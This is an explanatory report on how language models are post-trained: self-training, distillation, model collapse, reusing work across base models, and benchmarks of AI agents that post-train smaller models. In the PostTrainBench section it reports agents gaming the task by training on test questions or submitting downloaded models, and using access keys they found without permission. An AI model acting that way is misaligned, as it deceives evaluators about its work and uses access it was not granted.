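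Records of a scaffold's runs can also help train a model. Gao and colleagues gave strong models extra guidance on how to train other models, recorded their successful runs, and fine-tuned a smaller model on those records. The smaller model did much better at the same work without the guidance, so it had learned at least part of what the scaffold supplied.

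## Synthetic data and distillation

Developers can train some of the benefit of scaffolds and extra inference compute into a model's weights. To do this, they let a model use a lot of compute on each problem, keep the good answers and train a model to give such answers directly. They can make as much of this synthetic data as their chips allow. But a model can't learn much by copying itself, so how far this data can improve one base model depends on where the new information comes from.

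### Solving, checking and retraining

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this cycle to teach step-by-step reasoning to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. Show the model about ten problems with written reasoning, then have it reason through thousands of others.
2. Compare each final answer with the known one and discard the reasoning that led to wrong answers.
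3. Fine-tune the original model on the rest.
4. Return to step 1 with the new model, and stop when scores no longer rise.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with examples of reasoning in its prompt and 68.8% after this training. Fine-tuning it to answer without reasoning gave 60.0%. The model generated all the reasoning, and the answer key served only to select among its attempts. The new information came from that key. With five options per question, the key to all 9,741 training questions holds less than three kilobytes.

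The cycle stalls when the model stops solving new problems, since it learns nothing from its failures. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by giving the model the correct answer to a failed problem, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and training on that reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. This raised the CommonsenseQA score to 72.5%, almost equal to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that answered directly. But it barely helped on school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 10.1% to 10.7%. The model can also train on bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer, especially when a guess is right one time in five.

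Developers often keep several correct attempts at each problem, a method called rejection sampling. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 models make 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and kept up to 10 correct ones per problem. Training on these worked better than training on human-written solutions, even when the comparison used about 5,000 questions with one human or one model solution each. The model's own solutions may be easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would write anyway.

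Rejection sampling is closely related to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it also gets its information from the checker. The main difference is that the model stays fixed while it generates a whole batch of attempts. Reinforcement learning keeps updating the model and sampling from the latest version, which takes more compute for large models.

### How AlphaZero did it

The best-known example of this cycle comes from board games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of the more general AlphaZero. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then simulates 1,600 continuations, concentrating on promising moves, and produces better move probabilities than the network's own. Training adjusts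 the network to match the search's probabilities and to predict the winners of games the program plays against itself. The improved network then makes the search stronger.

After 40 days of training, the network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Search therefore still gave the network a much stronger player to imitate.

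Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, measured one turn of the same cycle in the board game Hex. They trained a network to imitate a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search. They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided search beat the original in 97% of games, while doubling the original's simulations instead won only 56%. They concluded that the speed of learning depends on how much better the search is than the network, which limits the gain from each round, and on how closely the new network can match the search.

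The comparison between Go programs and language models fails in at least two ways. A program can determine the winner of any finished Go game with almost no computation, but programs can check only some of a language model's answers. A Go program playing itself also has an endless supply of suitably difficult positions, because its opponent improves as fast as it does, whereas developers of language models have to find or write the problems.

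Making many attempts is also a weaker amplifier than tree search. Search can work out the exact consequences of a move to which the network gave a low probability, and so find strong moves that the network would rarely play. Picking the best of many attempts finds only solutions that the model already writes occasionally. If, as Yue and colleagues found, training makes a model more reliable without widening the set of problems it can solve, each round brings the model closer to a fixed limit, whereas in Go the search improves as the network does. Longer reasoning is probably a better amplifier than repeated attempts, since the model can find and correct its mistakes as it reasons.

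### Models that grade themselves

When no program can check an answer, the model can grade it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model by Meta, on 3,200 examples written by people. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored them out of five against a written guide. Yuan's team then trained it to favour its highest-scoring answer over its lowest. The model also got better at judging answers, so it produced better training data for the next round.

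The new information came from the people who wrote the examples and ranked the answers used to train the judge. Later rounds mostly applied those preferences to more prompts. The model improved at most kinds of request but not at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of such methods, rewards from a model judge are limited by the judge's competence. For example, a judge that can't tell a valid proof from a flawed one will reward both.

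*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a closed loop cannot add information on its own. This limit is weaker than it may seem, because in mathematics, Go and much of programming, the rules already determine the right answers, and a model can improve by working them out. But whether a new training method works depends on facts the model may not have, so somebody has to run the experiment.

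### Self-play on self-written problems

In an early self-play method called SPIN, a model learns to prefer human-written answers over those it wrote in the previous round. All the new information is in the human answers, so the gains stop once the model's answers resemble them. Newer systems such as R-Zero use no human tasks. One copy of the model, the challenger, writes problems at the edge of what another copy, the solver, can do, and both train on the results.

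Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tested why such systems stop improving. They used theorems written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs, and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained for this work. They chose 3,323 theorems as targets. For each one still unsolved, the challenger wrote a simpler, related theorem, and the solver made eight attempts at both. A third copy, the guide, rated how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem was. The challenger's reward was

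R = (1 − s) × g,

where s is the share of attempts that succeeded and g is the guide's score from 0 to 1. The reward was zero if every attempt failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30%. For example, a theorem solved in one attempt out of eight with a guide score of 0.2 earned 0.175, while one solved in four out of eight with a score of 0.9 earned 0.45.

Without the guide, the challenger learned to write difficult but useless theorems. More than 80% of them had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. But the guide raised the projected final solve rate only from 65.5% to 67.1%. Showing the challenger the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more, since a version with neither the targets nor the guide did no better than plain reinforcement learning. Freezing the challenger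 also worked poorly, because the solver soon mastered everything the frozen challenger could write.

With all its parts in place, self-play kept solving new theorems for 200 rounds. It solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that plain reinforcement learning never solved. Bailey and colleagues also report that the small model solved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. That comparison favors the small model, which had generated 6.3 million proofs by then, about 1,900 per target. Even this system was not fully closed, because its new information came from the compiler and from the targets, most of which derive from problems written by people.

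Self-play can also use facts from outside the model. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the model that writes the problems retrieves and verifies external material to establish the correct answers. According to the paper, earlier methods could draw only on the model's internal knowledge.

### Gains over repeated rounds

Most of these methods gain a lot in the first few rounds and little afterwards. The table shows results for several of them, each on a different test, so only the trend within each row is comparable. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the self-rewarding method and compared it with a version in which the model also judges its own judgements. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applied SPIN to spreadsheet formulas, and *R-Diverse* (2026) compared R-Zero with a version designed to keep its problems varied.

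| Method and measure | Early rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, competition mathematics (Singh and colleagues) | Most of a 6.3-point gain in round 1 | 41.0% in round 2, 41.9% in round 3 |
| Rejection sampling, programming (Singh and colleagues) | Most of the gain in round 1 | Lower in round 2 |
| Self-rewarding, win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (Yuan and colleagues) | 9.9% → 15.4% | 20.4% |
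| Self-rewarding, same test adjusted for answer length (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) | 26.9% → 30.4% → 34.9% | 35.5% in round 4 |
| Meta-rewarding, same adjusted test | 27.9% → 32.7% → 35.5% | 39.4% in round 4 |
| SPIN, spreadsheet formulas (*FormulaSPIN*) | 63.4% → 69.1% over four rounds | 68.9%, then 69.2% |
| R-Zero, mathematics average, 4-billion-parameter model (*R-Diverse*) | 49.1 in round 3 | 42.9 in round 5 |
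| R-Diverse, same average and model | Rising every round | 52.6 in round 5 |

Overfitting explains some of the slowdown. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, scores on the training problems kept rising with each round while test scores levelled off, and the decline occurred in programming, where there were only 2,342 training problems. Repeating the cycle still helped somewhat. Three separate rounds produced a mathematics score of 41.9%, compared with 40.3% when they collected three rounds' worth of data from the original model and trained on it once. The improved model probably solved problems that the original could not.

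With SPIN, the model's own formulas improved until they were about as good as it could make them, so it had little to learn from the next batch. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports the same pattern with a related method, which levelled off after three of six rounds. Methods that kept improving for longer changed something besides the solver, such as the judge or the supply of problems. Few researchers have gone beyond five or six rounds. Bailey and colleagues ran 200, but in a field with a perfect checker.

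### Learning from a teacher

In ordinary distillation, a student model trains on text written by a teacher model and gains information that the teacher has and it lacks. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2 model improved more when trained on the larger model's correct solutions than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions. If the teacher is reliable, its text doesn't need to be checked, and one pass is often enough.

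Ordinary distillation has a weakness, which is that the student sees only the teacher's good reasoning. When it later makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation that its training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers. The teacher reads each answer and gives a probability for every token the student chose, and training reduces the total

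Σₜ [log p_student(yₜ) − log p_teacher(yₜ)],

where yₜ is the token at position t. If the student writes "subtract" with a probability of 0.6 at a point where the teacher would do so with a probability of 0.06, that token adds log 10, or 2.3. A token on which the two agree adds nothing. The student therefore learns which step went wrong, whereas a right-or-wrong grade covers an answer of thousands of tokens. The developer usually needs the teacher's full probabilities, so this works best with its own models or open ones.

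In Anthony and colleagues' work on Hex, a network that learned how strongly the search favored each move was about 50 rating points stronger than one that learned only the move the search chose. Training on another 300,000 positions, sampled with the help of the network's own play, added 120 points, though some of that gain came from having more data.

Distillation can also obscure the contribution of a new pretraining run. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled o3 partly from GPT-4.5, which had a much larger base. If so, some of o3's improvement over its old base would be due to GPT-4.5's pretraining.

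### Model collapse

Training on synthetic data can also make models worse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models gradually degrade as each generation trains on the previous one's outputs. Rare material disappears first. Suppose that one text in 1,000 contains a certain unusual expression, and that each new model trains on 1,000 texts written by the last one. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression, in which case the next model can't learn it or pass it on. Small errors also build up, because each model learns to reproduce them from its predecessor's texts.

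Collapse in this strong form requires each generation to train only on the previous one's outputs, with no real data and nobody removing the bad ones. It also takes time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a minimum for how far the model drifts from the real distribution, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

1 − exp(−T² d / (128π n)),

where T is the number of generations, d the effective number of dimensions in the data and n the smallest number of samples in any generation. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 samples, the minimum is about 0.02 after 10 generations and 0.92 after 100. The formula applies to data that follow a bell curve, so it illustrates the mechanism and says little about when a language model would collapse.

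The simplest remedy is to keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that pooling real and synthetic data without weighting them is always worse than using the best weighting, and sometimes far worse when most of the data are synthetic. Collapse does not occur if newly collected real data get enough weight.

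Checking the synthetic data also helps. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of the synthetic data worked much better than training on the full unverified set, and sometimes better than training on a full set of human-written data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis of a simple statistical model, in which the benefit depends on the amount of data and on the verifier's strictness and bias. Bias is a particular worry over many rounds, because each round selects for it again.

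Filtering data with a checker doesn't guarantee lasting gains. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that when every round used the same amount of data, models trained on reward-filtered data improved at first and then got worse. Using more data in each successive round gave steadier gains, though there was still some decline after very long training.

Developers who run a few rounds of post-training are mostly safe from model collapse. Zelikman, Singh and their colleagues returned to the original base model in each round, and DeepSeek did so partway through building R1, so training restarted from weights pretrained on human text. The danger is greater when a long automated loop keeps training the same model on work that nobody can check.

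### Catching up and advancing

Distillation alone only lets a developer catch up, because a student that imitates its teacher perfectly is only as good as the teacher. Distilling specialists into one model, as DeepSeek did for V4, can produce a student that has a broader range of skills than any of its teachers but is no better than each specialist in that specialist's field.

Models that need less compute to run still matter when the stock of chips is fixed, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. But if distilled models are as brittle outside benchmarks as Epoch AI warns, some of those researchers would be less useful than their scores suggest.

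A student can surpass the original model if its teacher is that model amplified by more time to reason, more attempts or a checker that discards wrong answers. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the original PaLM 2 model scored 44.0% in competition mathematics when it made 64 attempts and submitted the most common answer. After training on its own checked solutions, it did nearly as well with a single attempt, scoring 41.9%. When the trained model also made 64 attempts, it scored 48.8%, surpassing the original with the same inference compute.

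For this to continue, the amplified model must stay well ahead of the plain one after each round, and something must reliably identify its good answers. Otherwise the student has nothing better to learn from, or learns the amplified model's mistakes too. Bailey and colleagues met both conditions in formal theorem proving, where the Lean compiler checks each proof, but much of AI research has no equivalent check.

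The compute needed for amplification also rises quickly as tasks get harder and longer. If a model succeeds in one of 100 attempts at a task, and each attempt takes a million tokens, each good example requires 100 million tokens. A training set of 10,000 such examples would take a trillion, about a fifteenth of the number that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, although the compute per token is not the same. Each new round would need a fresh set. If the trained model succeeded in one of 10 attempts, the next set on the same tasks would take a tenth as many tokens, but the model would have less left to learn from those tasks.

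## What carries over to the next base model

When a developer pretrains a new base model, it has to start post-training again because it can't simply copy the old model's training into the new weights. It still has what it built for the old model, such as data, environments and training code. Carryover is the part of this earlier work that still helps on the new base. The higher the carryover, the sooner the new model can overtake the old finished one, because the developer has less lost progress to win back.

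### What a developer keeps

| Product of post-training | Can the developer use it on a new base? | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Only if the new base continues from the old one; otherwise as a teacher | The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Mostly | Answers that should come from the new model itself |
| Environments | Yes | Tasks that have become too easy |
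| Graders | Programs, yes; model judges, partly | Training the judges and checking for new loopholes |
| Recipe: the order of stages, algorithms and settings | Mostly | Learning rates, data mix and length of each stage |
| Training code | Yes, if the architecture is similar | Support for new layers and larger sizes |
| Scaffolds | Yes | Rules that made up for the old model's weaknesses |

Written data carries over to a new model most easily, even between companies. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Olmo team fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two older models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Environments graded by programs carry over just as easily, because tests grade code the same way whichever model wrote it.

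Model judges are harder to reuse. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a method in which the model being trained also grades the answers, following written guides, and reinforcement learning improves its grading too. DeepSeek can reuse the guides and the small set of human annotations, but the grading skill is in the weights, so each new base model has to learn it again.

### One recipe on seven bases

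The best public evidence on recipes comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) developed a recipe of fine-tuning on examples, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at three sizes. About a month later, Ai2 used it on its own OLMo 2 models. Lambert said of the OLMo 2 work, "We just applied the recipe," in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*.

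The table shows MATH scores after each stage, and scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test, after the first and last stages. The OLMo 2 scores come from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

| Base model | MATH after fine-tuning | MATH after preference training | MATH after reinforcement learning | IFEval, first → last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 72.8 → 82.4 |
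| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 82.1 → 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 82.4 → 86.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 13.2 | 14.1 | 20.7 | 50.5 → 70.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.3 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 66.9 → 72.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.5 | 35.2 | 39.2 | 68.6 → 82.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 35.9 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 72.4 → 85.6 |

The last two stages together improved every base model on both tests, adding between 4 and 14 points on MATH. The gains were about as large on OLMo 2 as on Llama. These figures exclude any gains from the first stage.

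The largest OLMo 2 model gained more on MATH than the smaller ones, which fits an earlier remark in Interconnects that bigger base models can absorb more varied changes. The largest Llama model gained less than the smaller ones, but Lambert's team ran out of compute and stopped its reinforcement learning after 75 steps, while its score was still rising.

The recipe did need adjusting for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Lambert and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and removed two of the three kinds of reinforcement learning data. One was a set of school mathematics problems that the model already solved about 94% of the time, and the other was instruction-following data that had helped little in early runs. They could test few settings at this size because a single reinforcement learning step took about 1,500 seconds of training on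 240 GPUs, so even 75 steps took more than 31 hours.

OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than Llama. The team also collected new, separate preference data for the 7B and 13B models, including answers from development versions of OLMo 2, and trained new reward models for both. After the first round of reinforcement learning, the 13B model scored lower in mathematics than an earlier development version, so the team ran two more rounds. Ai2 later applied the recipe for its 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model to a 32B model.

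Some of a recipe's apparent quality may be specific to the tests its developers used. The finished Tülu models beat Meta's post-trained versions of the same bases on the tests that guided development, with averages of 65.1 against 62.9 at 8B and 76.2 against 74.1 at 70B. On tests that Lambert's team had not looked at during development, Meta's versions scored higher, with 36.4 against 34.2 at 8B and 51.3 against 47.2 at 70B.

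### A change of architecture

Llama and OLMo 2 have similar architectures. Olmo Hybrid is a harder test because it replaces three quarters of the model's attention layers, which look back over all the earlier text, with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that the team chose this mix by training candidate designs on the same data with the same settings. According to Ai2, the base model needed 49% fewer training tokens than its predecessor, Olmo 3, to reach the same accuracy on a general knowledge test.

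Only part of this advantage survived post-training. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* reports that the Olmo 3 recipe produced a model substantially better than Olmo 3 at knowledge but substantially worse at extended reasoning. Lambert's best guess is that much of the fine-tuning data came from stronger teacher models, and that a base model that learns differently may need different teachers. He expects better data to recover more of the gain.

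The training code also carried over badly. Recurrent layers should use less memory on long texts, which would reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning. But the open-source software for running models was poorly optimised for them, and the team had to switch off two speed-ups to keep the calculations accurate. Reinforcement learning therefore took more compute on the hybrid model than on the older one. Interconnects predicted that the software would take another three to six months to catch up.

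### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

DeepSeek has reused its methods for longer than any other developer with comparable documentation. It trained R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the resulting answers, and extended this approach in later releases in the V3 line. V3.1, released in August 2025, combined R1's long reasoning and V3's quick answers in one model. For V3.2, released in December, DeepSeek trained six specialist models with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one model on their outputs, and then ran reinforcement learning on it with a mixture of tasks.

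With V4, released in April 2026, DeepSeek applied these methods to new base models. It pretrained V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) and V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) on more than 32 trillion tokens each. It kept most of the V3.2 pipeline, including GRPO with similar settings, and built its training infrastructure on V3.2's. But it replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models.

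The base models' scores suggest why DeepSeek still needed all of this post-training. V4-Pro's base scored 55.2% on a test of factual recall, compared with 28.3% for V3.2's base. But it scored only four points higher on MATH, at 64.5%, and almost five points lower on one programming test. The larger base had far more knowledge but lacked the long, careful reasoning that reinforcement learning had produced in earlier models.

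### Distilling an old model into a new base

On-policy distillation could transfer such skills without repeating all the reinforcement learning. In this method, a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. The old finished model would be the teacher and the new base model the student. The new base would first need a little fine-tuning so that it could produce usable answers. It would then attempt the old tasks while training moved its predictions towards the teacher's.

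Learning the skills from a teacher model should be much quicker than rediscovering them, because the teacher can correct every attempt, even on problems that the new base model almost never solves by itself.

*DeepSeek-V4* shows how to do this with several teachers. Training minimises

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · D(student ‖ teacherᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight given to teacher i and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. In practice, the mathematics specialist guides the student on mathematics and the coding specialist on code.

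Developers often estimate D from only the token the student sampled. Suppose the student gives "subtract", "add" and "divide" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.06, 0.9 and 0.04. The estimate is 2.3 if the student writes "subtract", −1.1 if it writes "add" and 0.9 if it writes "divide". The true value is the average of these estimates weighted by the student's probabilities, which is 1.14. DeepSeek found that such noisy estimates often made training unstable, so it compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

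Storing a teacher's probabilities takes about 128,000 numbers for each position in the text. DeepSeek instead stored each teacher's last internal state and recalculated the probabilities when it needed them. For a teacher the size of V4-Pro, this takes 7,168 numbers per position, about 18 times fewer.

The student and teacher also need matching vocabularies for a direct comparison. DeepSeek kept V3's tokenizer for V4 and added only a few special tokens, which would make it easier to distil an older DeepSeek model into a V4 base. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists KDFlow, which supports distillation between models with different tokenizers.

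However, V4 is not a documented case of moving skills from an old base to a new one, because *DeepSeek-V4* does not say that any of the teachers came from an older base. DeepSeek probably trained them on V4's own bases. The method has other benefits. According to Interconnects, mixing mathematics, code and agent tasks in one reinforcement learning run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. Training separate specialists avoids this, and different teams can train them at the same time. Xiaomi used the method before DeepSeek, and Nvidia used it twice for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with updated teachers in the second round.

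Some outsiders have suggested that OpenAI post-trained GPT-5.5 quickly by distilling it partly from GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's success with very large models makes this technically plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Distillation pushes the student away from outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability, even when those outputs are correct, so a larger base might learn to imitate the weaker model. If OpenAI did this, it would probably have needed further reinforcement learning on GPT-5.5 itself to get the full benefit of the new base.

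### Moving the change in the weights

Another approach is to move the effect of training directly. Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its post-trained version gives a task vector:

τ = θ_trained − θ_base.

Adding λτ to the weights of a related model, where λ sets the strength, can give that model some of the same skill without training. A chat vector is a task vector from a model trained to hold conversations. When researchers added Llama 2's chat vector to versions of Llama 2 that had received more pretraining in another language, the resulting models could follow instructions in that language.

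The two models must have the same shape, because each number in the vector belongs to one particular weight. V4-Flash represents each token with 4,096 numbers and V4-Pro with 7,168, so DeepSeek could not add a vector from one to the other. The models must also have a common origin, because pretraining starts from random weights, and a feature that sits in unit 7 of one model may sit in unit 300 of another. A vector that strengthens unit 7 would then strengthen the right feature in the first model and an unrelated one in the second.

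Merging works much better when the models are closely related. The OLMo 2 team took one pretrained 7B model, continued its training three times with the same data in different orders, and averaged the three sets of weights. It repeated this for six data mixtures and measured four scores for each. The averaged model matched or beat the best single model in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but in the other a mathematics score fell from 60.5 to 43.0. DeepSeek also reports that merging specialists' weights often reduces performance, which was one reason it chose distillation.

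Weight differences could help a developer that refreshes an existing base model with mid-training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1, but they are unlikely to help after a new pretraining run.

### Where old work stops helping

Better bases make some training tasks useless, such as the school mathematics problems that Lambert's team removed at 405B. If a model solves each problem 94% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group will succeed about 37% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from that group under GRPO. But a better base may also let developers use tasks they had set aside as too hard. If the old base solved a task once in 1,000 attempts, the new one may solve it once in 50, which is about the minimum pass rate that some buyers of environments want.

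A training stage that helps small models can harm a large one. Preference training raised Llama's MATH score by 10.5 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B, but lowered it by 3.5 at 405B. Reinforcement learning then more than made up the loss. The drop may have occurred because Lambert's team could afford to try only a few settings, but developers face the same problem with every larger base model, because each test costs more.

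Old scaffolds can also get in the way. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Athanor* that earlier versions of their system, which prescribed more of the research procedure, constrained stronger agents more than they helped. Sometimes the problem is only a mismatch in format. DeepSeek's V3.2 discarded its earlier reasoning at each new user message, while V4 keeps it throughout a task that uses tools. Some scaffolds send tool output to the model as if a user had written it, so V4 may not recognise that it is in such a task and may lose its reasoning. DeepSeek recommends running V4 with reasoning turned off in these scaffolds.

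Reusing a recipe can also limit further improvement. For Olmo 3, the Ai2 team added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding R1's. Lambert considers this simpler but thinks the newer recipes leave more room for continued improvement.

### A simple formula for carryover

Suppose that new post-training work adds a compute-equivalent gain of g on each base. Let Gₙ be the total gain from post-training on base number n, compared with that base before any post-training. If a fraction k of the logarithm of the previous total passes on, then

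ln Gₙ = ln g + k ln Gₙ₋₁, which is the same as Gₙ = g × (Gₙ₋₁)^k.

At k = 0 no gains carry over to the next base model, and at k = 1 all of them do. The table uses g = 10, which is close to Ho and Berg's central estimate for the gain from reasoning.

| Base | Total gain if k = 0.3 | Total gain if k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 10 × 10^0.3 ≈ 20 | 10 × 10^0.8 ≈ 63 |
| Third | 10 × 20^0.3 ≈ 25 | 10 × 63^0.8 ≈ 275 |

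These figures exclude improvements in pretraining. For any k below 1, the total approaches a ceiling of g^(1/(1−k)), which is about 27 for k = 0.3 and 100,000 for k = 0.8. With k = 0.3, post-training has contributed nearly all it can by the third base model, and later generations would improve almost entirely through better pretraining. With k = 0.8, post-training makes the third base model's total 4.4 times the second's.

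The formula treats the gain from new work as constant, although inherited gains may use up the easiest improvements. It also leaves out the compute needed to repeat the training. A developer may know exactly how to reproduce a skill and still need a reinforcement learning run as large as pretraining to do so.

A developer could estimate k by post-training a new base with only inherited materials. If the old total gain was 10 and the inherited materials gave a gain of 4, k would be ln 4 / ln 10, or about 0.6. The published results for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are in points rather than compute-equivalent gains, so they can't be used to calculate k. But the Tülu 3 recipe worked about as well on OLMo 2 as on Llama, which suggests that k for recipes and data is closer to 0.8 than to 0.3 when the architecture is similar. Olmo Hybrid's losses in reasoning suggest that k is lower when the architecture changes.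 For skills that come from very large reinforcement learning runs, k probably depends on how well an old model can teach a new base, but there is little public evidence on this.

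## Agents that post-train other models

In most of the work described so far, people chose the data, wrote the training code and decided what to try next. A software feedback loop would need AI systems to do those jobs. Since March 2026, several research groups have tested whether AI agents can do them by giving the agents a small base model and some GPUs, then measuring how good the resulting model is.

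### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test that much of the later work uses. In each task, an agent had ten hours on a single H100 GPU to improve a base model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on one benchmark. Each agent faced 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models with seven benchmarks. The agent had internet access but was given no starter code or training data. It was not allowed to train on the test questions, change the evaluation or submit a different model. A language model checked every run for cheating, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

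The overall score weights each benchmark by 1/(official score − base score), where the official score is that of the developer's own post-trained version, so closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same amount, about 6.2 points. The base models scored 7.5 overall and the official versions 51.1. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2, closing about 36% of the gap.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with solved examples in the prompt | After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
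|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA, doctoral-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval, short Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL, calling software tools | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| HealthBench-Easy, health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
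| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Much of that 36% was easy to get. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt, enough to show the expected answer format, raised the base models' score to 18.1 without any training. Opus 4.6 beat that score entirely because of tool calling. On the other six benchmarks, the models it trained did slightly better than the prompted base models on two and worse on four.

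Agents beat the official versions of models on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on tool calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had to train only one skill, whereas Google had to build a general assistant.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It started training on about 203,000 examples, but the command hit a time limit after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and found that a missing configuration file was stopping the evaluation. The model then scored 28.7%, and a final round of training on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's model calls cost $4.62. The agent handled the failures sensibly, but timing a few training steps at the start would have saved most of the six hours.

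Some agents cheated by training on test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate synthetic data without permission. Newer models have also cheated. In another team's preliminary runs on the same kind of task, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either produced widely varying results or trained on the test data, so the team went back to Opus 4.6 for its experiments.

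### Higher scores during 2026

Agents' scores rose quickly because both models and scaffolds improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 in Rank and colleagues' tests, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reported a top score of 27.9. In July 2026 the benchmark's developers released version 1.1, which they had revised to make cheating harder. Gao and colleagues list four official scores on that version.

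| Agent | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | 60% |

Gao and colleagues also measured DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 36.4, but their set-up gave the agents more help, so this score isn't directly comparable with the official ones.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a scaffold for post-training, with written workflows and scripts for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. For example, the agent has to look at how the benchmark presents its questions before it formats any training data, and has to try a small run before a full one. After each evaluation it reads 15 randomly chosen answers and records whether the failures came from the data, the training or the prompt format. The scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9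 and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1 to 19.6.

Much of the gain seems to come from avoiding mistakes. When Yu and colleagues removed the evaluation workflow, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. Without the training workflow, the system scored 20.2 on the Qwen3-4B tasks, compared with 26.7 for the plain agent, which has no workflows, and 32.6 for the full system. People wrote these workflows from their own experience, so the agents aren't responsible for all of the gain.

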